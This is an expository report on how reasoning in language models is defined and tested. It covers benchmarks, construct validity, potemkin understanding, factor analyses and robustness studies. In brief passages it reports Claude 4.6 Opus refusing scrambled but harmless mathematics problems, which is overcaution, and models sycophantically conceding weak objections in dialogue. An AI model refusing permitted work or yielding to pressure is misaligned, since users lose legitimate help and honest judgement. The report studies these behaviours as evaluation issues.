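# Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models Beyond Question-Answering Benchmarks

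## What counts as reasoning, and three ways to test for it

Researchers who evaluate reasoning in language models study whether these systems can think a matter through, and how well. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Other evidence comes from hard problems that models solve. A smaller, less systematic body of evidence comes from long conversations in which a person proposes ideas, objects to them and observes how the model handles the exchange. Researchers disagree about which of these sources reveals advanced reasoning, partly because they define reasoning differently.

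### Language models and reasoning models

Developers train a language model to predict text and then train it further to answer, converse and carry out tasks. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe these two stages in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, a neural network (layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights) processes text and code, often trillions of words. At each point it estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT by training it on example conversations and then on people's rankings of its replies.

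A reasoning model is a language model that has also been trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem that needs a long series of dependent steps in a single pass. Writing down partial results lets the model use them in later steps. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps also accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

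OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of research-grade mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who doubts that models reason has to account for these results, which would have made a human mathematician famous. It is still unclear how far such results carry over to questions for which nobody has an answer key and no program can check the work.

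### A working definition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an everyday example of reasoning. A man wakes, recalls that it rained in the night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, concludes that the streets are wet and picks his shoes accordingly. Boghossian calls this a "reasoned change in view", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. In such a change, a person starts with some beliefs and, by reasoning, adds new ones or gives up old ones.

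On Boghossian's influential account, which Millière and Buckner summarise, such a change counts as reasoning, and not just one thought setting off another, only if the thinker takes the premises to justify the conclusion. A system without beliefs could not meet that condition however good its proofs were, and philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Others find the condition too intellectual, since it seems to rule out animals and much of what people do without noticing. They look instead at the kind of process involved. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on that particular string of words, whereas inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works whatever P and Q are about. A system that applies procedures this general has a better claim to be reasoning.

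*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) offers a definition designed for testing: reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in a question to those in an answer. In the paper's notation, a solver given an input x passes through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition H(x, sₖ) = 1. A fixed recipe also has several steps, but in a search, what the solver has found so far determines the next step and when to stop.

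This report defines reasoning more loosely than any of these, as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that support it. The definition does not depend on consciousness or belief. The conclusion and the steps can fail separately. A lucky guess can reach a sound conclusion without supporting steps, and a careful argument from a false premise can reach a wrong conclusion even when its steps are well connected.

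Some consider even this too generous. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) surveys the definitions in use, finds that most amount to thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models do not do this. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution κ(·|x) over the next token. Rewording x without changing its logic should barely change a logical system's distribution. Training does not guarantee this stability, and Højer cites experiments in which models lacked it. He would replace the term "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense.

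The Markov description alone does little to settle whether a model reasons, because it also fits a program that checks proofs without error on an ordinary computer with finite memory. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a system only predicts tokens because its developers trained it to predict tokens. This inference confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full account of what it can do. Højer's other point, that nothing in the training objective enforces consistency, is harder to dismiss. Researchers therefore have to test each model's consistency by varying the wording or the subject and checking whether its judgement holds.

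"High-level" reasoning requires more than supporting a conclusion. The reasoner must also apply a concept to an unfamiliar case, recognise which objections to a view matter, and revise the view only for good reasons. Some of these abilities already appear in the technical literature. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, includes adapting across domains and revising conclusions under new evidence among the usual signs of reasoning. However, high-level reasoning does not fit well into a common division of the subject. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates formal reasoning, the rule-based handling of symbols in logic, mathematics and code, from informal reasoning, which consists of everyday intuitive judgements. Arguing about whether a concept fits an unfamiliar case belongs to neither category, because it has no rules to follow but requires more than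 intuition.

### One concept, three tests

The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent on it, even though that money can't be recovered either way. A tester can examine a model's grasp of this fallacy, for example, in three ways.

A question-answering test is a benchmark of separate questions, each scored against a known answer. An item might describe a firm that has spent 8 million on a production line. Finishing the line would cost another 3 million and bring in 2 million, but the director wants to finish so that the 8 million "isn't wasted". The model has to choose the name of his error from four options. A model that picks "sunk cost fallacy" may have thought about the firm's position, or it may have been trained on many textbook passages where "wasted" appears next to a sum already spent. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point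 about a real item from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions, in which the solver has to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A solver can answer at once if they know the term "appeal to ignorance", but could hardly derive it otherwise.

Teachers accept such answers from students, usually with good reason. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, patterned ways. A student who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the error. Inferring understanding from a few right answers works for models only if they misunderstand things in the ways people do.

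Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define, using 32 concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one so that it did or did not fit. When they judged whether a given example fit the concept, their error score was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is guessing, so somewhat more than a quarter of their judgements were wrong. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have long been superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Whatever the exact rates, a correct definition is not enough to show that a model can use the concept.

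A problem-solving test sets a task whose solution the solver must build over many steps and which can be checked when finished. Suppose the firm has 10 million left and three projects under way. Project A has already taken 8 million, needs 6 more and will return 7. Project B has taken 1, needs 5 and will return 9. Project C has taken 2, needs 4 and will return 6. The best plan is to finish B and C, for a gain of 6 million. A manager who feels bound to rescue A will pair it with C and gain 3 million. A solver could guess the best plan for three projects, but could not realistically guess it for three hundred, some of them sharing equipment. Checking a proposed plan against the budget and comparing its return with another plan's would still take only arithmetic.

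A correct plan is therefore much stronger evidence than a correct label. But an optimisation program given only the future costs and returns will also find the best plan, even though it has no concept of a sunk cost. Whoever set the problem had already done the conceptual work by deciding which quantities count. The test also works only when there is something to check.

In a sustained conceptual dialogue, the participants define ideas, challenge them, apply them to new cases and revise them over a long conversation. Suppose the model has given the textbook definition of the sunk cost fallacy. The questioner describes a government that keeps paying for a bridge partly so that contractors will go on trusting its word. A good reply is that this trust is a future benefit, so the case is not a counterexample. The questioner then describes a woman who is finishing the boat her late father spent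 ten years building, even though a better boat would cost less. His effort is part of why the finished boat matters to her. Either she is committing the fallacy or the definition needs an amendment, perhaps that past spending may count when it gives the result a value it would otherwise lack.

The questioner objects that the amendment excuses everyone, since the director can say that he values finishing too. This objection matters, and the model needs a new distinction to answer it. It could say that the director falsely believes finishing will rescue the 8 million, while the daughter knows what she is paying. The questioner may also object that "sunk cost" is an accountant's term and so cannot apply to boats, which the model should answer in a sentence at most. A model that concedes both objections has shown sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to.

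Whether the daughter is making a mistake is a conceptual question. It has no accessible correct answer or agreed method, but arguments about it can still make progress. The dialogue tests the abilities that "high-level" adds, but it is the hardest of the three formats to score because somebody has to judge whether the new distinction was any good. The questioner thought of the boat, and may have done more of the thinking than the transcript suggests. A change of mind also looks much the same in the transcript whether an argument or pressure produced it.

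Where an answer key exists, researchers can at least measure how often a model's answers stay correct after an objection. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) does this with GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems on which most recent models score near the maximum. Each model answered a problem, a second copy of the same model argued for a contradictory answer, and the first copy then reconciled the two. All 21 models lost accuracy. OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.1% to 93.6%, while GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2%, a difference that first-answer scores alone would not have shown. Since nearly all the first answers were right, the best response was almost always to keep them, so the experiment measures steadiness much better than it measures the ability to revise a view that deserves revising.

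### Turing's oral examination

The idea of testing a machine by talking to it predates benchmarks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

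In the Turing test as most people know it, a machine passes if the judge fails to identify it as a machine. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

Later in the paper, Turing introduces a more demanding idea in reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had declared that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replies that the game, without the third player, is already used as an oral examination, or *viva voce*, to find out whether someone "really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion'". In his invented example, an examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet why its first line compares someone to a summer's day, and whether "a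 spring day" would do as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, the candidate adds, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is special.

The last reply is the most interesting because the candidate answers a case that seems to fit the words by drawing a distinction that no one had supplied, much as the model must do with the bridge and the boat. Turing rested his case on answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, which is a different standard from evading detection for five minutes. He invented the exchange, so it shows what he would have accepted as evidence but is not itself evidence.

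The philosopher Ned Block later raised a difficulty for every test of this sort. He imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. It would pass the oral examination without understanding anything. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally such machines, because they have a limited capacity to memorise and produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A milder worry remains. If a model was trained on most of what people have published about sunk costs, its training data may include another version of the boat example.

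In practice, fixed sets of questions replaced conversation. They are cheap to run, every model gets the same items, anyone can repeat the test later, and the result is a number that fits in a table. An oral examination needs a knowledgeable examiner for each candidate, takes a different course each time, and ends in an opinion. Nwadike and colleagues describe how developers now announce new models with the percentage of questions answered correctly, often on benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning, so that reasoning has in practice come to mean answer accuracy. Whether it should is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

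## When a test score supports a claim about ability

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they measure constructs, which are things such as intelligence and anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Reasoning ability is also a construct, in people and language models alike, so a test score is only indirect evidence of it. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) notes that the American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By that definition, a test can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. For example, a written driving test may show that someone knows the road signs without showing that they can drive.

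Benchmarks for language models raise the same difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks that their makers describe as tests of mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems. Both scores may be accurate, but neither can simply be read as the model's level of mathematical reasoning.

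### Three accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) ties the meaning of a construct to its "nomological network", the lawful relations that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, psychologists expect reasoning to correlate with working memory and to be largely independent of emotional intelligence. Scores on a new reasoning test should therefore correlate with measures of related abilities (convergent validity) and not with measures of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). If the scores correlate most strongly with vocabulary size, the test probably measures vocabulary.

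Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane treated validity as a question of whether the evidence justifies the inferences people draw from a score. On this account, validity also covers how people use the result. Suppose a school uses a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before starting kindergarten. To justify the policy, the school would need evidence that low scorers do better if they wait, not just a correlation between test scores and later marks. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this account uses one word for two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether its use can be defended.

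Denny Borsboom's causal account is the strictest of the three. It requires that the construct exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores, much as differences in temperature move the mercury in a thermometer.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) weighs the three accounts for language models and prefers the oldest. The causal account would require researchers to find reasoning inside a model, but so far they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The inferential account doesn't require this, but it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

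Freiesleben therefore proposes that researchers draw up the network before they write any questions. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores into a weighted average, and check whether that average relates to other abilities as the theory predicts. Some studies report models with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory, which the theory does not predict. This mismatch alone cannot show whether the benchmarks are bad or the theory does not fit models, but Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first.

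Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues against starting from a theory of human abilities at all, because models and people are different kinds of system. Kearns cites Ilić and Gignac, who sorted benchmark tasks by the Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities but did not get a statistical model with acceptable fit. This is only weak evidence against applying the human theory to language models, because nobody had designed the tasks to measure those abilities. Psychologists' own practice is also an awkward example to follow, since according to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few of them test their measures against a nomological network, and the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

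### One score, four inferences

Kane's version of the inferential account is the most practical of these ideas because it breaks a claim into steps that can fail separately. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validation as an argument in which the tester states what a score is supposed to show, then examines each assumption needed to get from the score to that claim. This method can be applied to the small DeepSeek model's 90.5% on GSM8K.

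The first inference is from the model's answers to the score. GSM8K's scoring rule requires the final answer to match a key exactly. It can mark down a correct answer in an unexpected format and give full credit for a right number reached by bad arithmetic. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* lists trials of the wording and scoring options among the evidence for this inference.

The next step is to generalise from the observed score to expected performance on similar questions. If the test had 1,000 questions drawn at random, the standard error would be √(0.905 × 0.095 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the expected score would probably lie within two points of 90.5%. But this estimate is valid only if the questions represent school arithmetic problems in general and the model did not see them in training. If contamination raised the score by ten points, the standard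 error would not show it.

Extrapolation is the step from school arithmetic to mathematical reasoning as a general ability. The 13.3% score on OlymMATH Hard undermines this step. The GSM8K result may support the claim that the model can solve short word problems, but it does not support a claim about mathematics in general. Adding a thousand more GSM8K questions would strengthen the generalisation but not the extrapolation.

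The last inference leads to a decision, such as letting the model fill in tax forms. Freiesleben uses this case to explain criterion validity, which requires checking that models with higher scores fill in the forms better. Even then, the decision depends on how serious mistakes would be and whether a person will catch them.

The chain also works for non-numerical evidence. The primer's definitions cover written narratives as well as scores, so an examiner's account of a long conversation can go through the same steps. The early steps are weak, because another examiner might judge the replies differently and one conversation is a very small sample. But the extrapolation step requires a smaller inference if the claim is about the ability to develop and defend ideas.

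### What benchmark makers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers support these inferences. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. After a keyword search and a first screening by a language model, 29 experts in the two fields selected and reviewed 445 papers, each presenting a benchmark. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of them.

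Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning. A high score on such a benchmark may show reasoning only as its makers define it, so extrapolating from the score is risky.

The choice of questions often made it harder to generalise from a benchmark's scores. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

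Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never defended it. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat uncertain, since agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low rate of statistical testing is probably among the more reliable findings, because a reviewer can see whether a paper reports a test, whereas whether a definition is "contested" is open to dispute.

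### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to use concepts they could define. They also gave a formal argument about when such exams are valid tests of models.

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each string valid or invalid, and one interpretation, f*, is correct. People's interpretations belong to a small set, F_h. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on every string in S is f*.

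Models' interpretations belong to a set, F_l. If F_l = F_h, a keystone set tests a model's understanding as well as it tests a person's. But F_l may include an interpretation that agrees with f* on every keystone and differs from it elsewhere. A model with that interpretation would pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

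Their condition is stronger than it needs to be. A model could misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, and the exam would still be valid as long as every such misunderstanding caused an error on at least one keystone question. Examiners who knew what mistakes models make could write questions to catch them.

The seven models did poorly on the tests of using a concept. The researchers also ran two tests of consistency on nine models. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether what it had produced was an example. They doubled the rate at which the judgment disagreed with the original output, so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. The average score was 0.22, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini at 0.03.

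The other test began with questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five more questions on the same concept, answered them, and graded the answers. It also graded deliberately flawed answers, in case it simply approved of everything. The average score was 0.62 on the same doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades differed from what was expected. An unexpected grade means the model made an error in either answering or grading, but the test misses errors that it repeats in both. The researchers therefore regard the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding.

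Critics have challenged what the argument assumes about people. Students memorise definitions and standard problems, and some pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and the paper gives no way to prove that any other set of questions is. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models then did only modestly better. But they set a severe standard by counting a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions. If that means ten correct answers in a row, a model that is right 90% of the time would meet the standard on only about 35% of concepts.

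Critics also complain that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The researchers offer examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these examples don't measure how large the gap is between people's ability to define a concept and their ability to use it. Critics also question the material on psychological biases, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The researchers hired behavioural scientists online to label the posts, but a short post may not contain enough information to determine whether its writer is committing a fallacy. Others object that doubling the scores makes the failures look larger. That criticism is fair for the classification score but not for the failure rates in producing and editing examples, which the researchers did not double.

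The two consistency tests also give conflicting results. Gemini 2.0 did well on the first (0.09) and worst on the second (0.86), while GPT-4o did worst on the first and better than most on the second. Across the nine models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models is a small sample, but the correlation should be positive if both tests measure how well a model grasps concepts. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, at least one of them is measuring something else.

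### Estimating abilities from many scores

Researchers can also look for abilities that would explain a model's scores on many tests at once. The usual tool is a latent factor model, x = Lf + e, where x lists one language model's scores on several tasks, f lists its levels on a smaller set of hidden abilities, L records how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e is error. Researchers can then express the nomological network's predictions as numbers in L. For example, two mathematics tasks should depend heavily on the same ability, and a history quiz should depend on it much less.

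Language models complicate the method because they vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mistaken size for ability, so he collected the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied puzzles and language problems. Using a standard factor model, he found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and followed the models' size fairly closely (R² = 0.47). He concluded that this factor was largely a stand-in for size, and that the "artificial general ability" Ilić and Gignac had reported probably was too.

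His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the abilities directly. In simplified form, f = w log n + ε, where f is an ability, n is the number of adjustable weights in the language model, w is the effect of size on that ability, and ε is the part size doesn't explain. The structured capabilities model also assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The fitted model had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as deduction and detecting sarcasm, and the third in keeping track of a situation over several steps.

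Kearns's own comparisons cast doubt on whether accounting for size produced this neater result. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term split the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change seems to come from the curve. All three factors still correlated with size.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities could predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference came from a single task about the order of events in time. Separating size from ability is sensible, but this evidence does not establish that the three factors are real abilities.

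Any such analysis also depends on which models and tasks it includes. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by defining the abilities in advance and rating the questions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the social sciences, and other features that make a question harder, such as its length. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five human raters.

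The ratings suggest that benchmarks often measure something other than what their makers say. Zhou and colleagues wanted a benchmark's questions to require widely varying levels of the ability it is meant to test (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and little of anything else (a mean below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both counts. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. These thresholds are debatable, however. A benchmark of only very hard logic problems would fail the first requirement for lack of variety, though it might be an excellent test of whether a model can solve such problems.

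To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand on that scale. At each level they use only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a wrong answer to a question with easy logic and obscure chemistry does not count as a failure of logic. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results and take the area under it, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 would answer about half of these questions correctly at level 4.

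This explains the small DeepSeek model's conflicting scores. Its estimated abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while OlymMATH Hard questions reach 4 and even 5 on some of them. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and 61.8% on the easier OlymMATH set. GPQA demands less reasoning than that set, but it also demands a good deal of scientific knowledge. Claims that models can reason and claims that they cannot may both rest on sound results if the tests demanded different amounts of reasoning.

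Zhou and colleagues then used the demand ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would achieve 50%. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar material but worse on new tasks and benchmarks.

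That is better evidence for extrapolation than a benchmark average, because it comes from questions unlike those used to build the predictor. However, it only covers questions that have answers. The set also contained very few good questions above level 5, where much of the interest now is, and the newest models tested were from the same generation as OpenAI's o1.

### Competence and performance

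Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may get an answer wrong when tired, and a person who doesn't may copy the right one from a neighbour. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models and stress that a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, or pass without having it.

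A model can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in which the solver decides what a pronoun refers to. A storm brings a tree down on a house, and the owner needs to have "it" removed or, in another version, repaired. "It" is the tree in the first version and the roof in the second. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model that had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases. RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of its success on the original test probably came from word associations, since people write about repairing roofs more often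 than repairing trees.

A low score can also understate a model's ability. Some of the concepts in the Potemkin experiments involve rhyme, but a language model processes tokens and has no direct access to how words sound. A model that correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme and then writes lines that do not rhyme may understand the scheme but not know enough about pronunciation to follow it. A required answer format can also lower the score of a model that has solved the problem.

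This defence is risky because anyone who believes that a model can reason can blame each failure on some incidental difficulty, and anyone who doubts it can attribute each success to memory or shortcuts. Either explanation is useful only if it leads to a test. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model separately on incidental skills, such as following a format, and letting it try again when only the format was wrong. For rhyme, an examiner could give the model pairs of rhyming words and ask it to build the verse from them. If it still put the words in the wrong places, the examiner could rule out pronunciation as the cause.

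## Question-answering tests

How a question-answering test is scored depends on the form of its answers. MMLU offers four options for each question, so a program can check which letter the model chose. Mathematics benchmarks usually ask for a number or a short expression, which a program can also check. When a correct answer can be worded in many ways, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

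Multiple-choice scores include some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a fraction q of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is p = q + (1 − q)/k, which rearranges to:

q = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

With four options, a score of 70% corresponds to answering 60% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 25% to answering none without guessing. The correction assumes that when the model guesses, it picks at random from all four options. A model that could always rule out two options, but had to guess between the other two, would score about 50%, which the formula would convert to a third of the questions answered without guessing.

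Questions without multiple-choice options are harder to answer correctly by guessing. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), some makers of mathematics benchmarks also choose answers that are hard to guess. However, a model can still reach the right answer through invalid steps.

Because these tests cost little to run, researchers can ask enough questions to detect small differences between models. If one model scores 75% and another 70% on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so chance alone would rarely produce the gap. An examiner could not hold enough conversations to compare models this precisely. A fixed test also lets researchers track progress over time. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 Pro's score on FrontierMath Tier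 4 in December 2025 as 31.3%. Nine months later, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Altered questions

Published questions tend to end up in training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four small open models for signs that they had memorised MATH, a collection of competition problems. Their contamination scores ranged from 26.3% to 70.8%, against about 14.8% for an older model. On a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators, the score was 0% for every model, which suggests that the method doesn't mistake new text for memorised text. The researchers conclude that the models solve many of the original questions from memory. The scores don't establish this, because a model can remember a question's wording and still work out the answer.

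A more direct test is to change the questions and see whether the model still gets them right. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made this approach well known. The researchers turned GSM8K questions into templates to generate many versions with different names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed. In another set of questions, the researchers added a clause meant to have no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

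Ambiguous questions may explain part of that drop. If a problem asks how many eggs a farmer can sell and mentions that six are cracked, it is reasonable to subtract six. When critics removed the clauses that could plausibly matter, they found a much smaller effect. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about altered problems on which all three of its solving methods failed in the same way, and suggests testing those problems on people.

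Newer models handle altered questions much better. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid, or interleaved it with a second problem. When a problem needed decoding, the prompt explained how. Averaged over the 13 versions, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The scores of two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%.

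Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. The refusals don't show that it couldn't have solved the problems. The open models' losses are also hard to interpret, because a model has to unscramble the text before it can do any mathematics, and this is difficult for models that process text in multi-letter tokens. The best models lost little, but the numbers and answers stayed the same, so they could have unscrambled a problem and then recalled its answer. The experiment shows that these models can handle strange formatting, but it doesn't rule out contamination.

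*FormInv* (2026) tested a gentler change, rewording, by giving nine models differently worded versions of the same theorems. On 100 hard theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, had the lowest inconsistency scores, at 17.3% and 17.6%. On easier theorems, where accuracy was 86% to 96%, reasoning made no clear difference to consistency. Inconsistency was higher on the hard theorems, but some of that increase is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right has few chances to give inconsistent answers.

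### Invented languages

Researchers can also test models on material that did not exist during training. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a common name for the idea that a language model only recombines patterns of words. The researchers described invented languages to models without giving any examples of correct output. They designed the languages so that following the instructions would require text very unlike anything in the model's training data. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, OLMo, and the base version of Llama 3, which has had only the first stage of training. Each produced 50 outputs per task.

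The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. These pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's median output when the prompt listed them but asked for an ordinary story, and 56.6% when the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Llama hardly used them in either case.

In the second group, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs.

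The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. One had about 15 rules and two sets of tense endings, in which the past ending of the first set was the future ending of the second. Another had about 17 rules, and its answer consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the key, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 on this task. GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen3 with thinking occasionally matched the keys exactly.

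Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the models must have formed abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions, because superficial word patterns would have favoured different output. They explicitly don't claim to have shown reasoning. The exact translations are their best evidence, since a model could satisfy the letter-pair instructions with the right kind of gibberish. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

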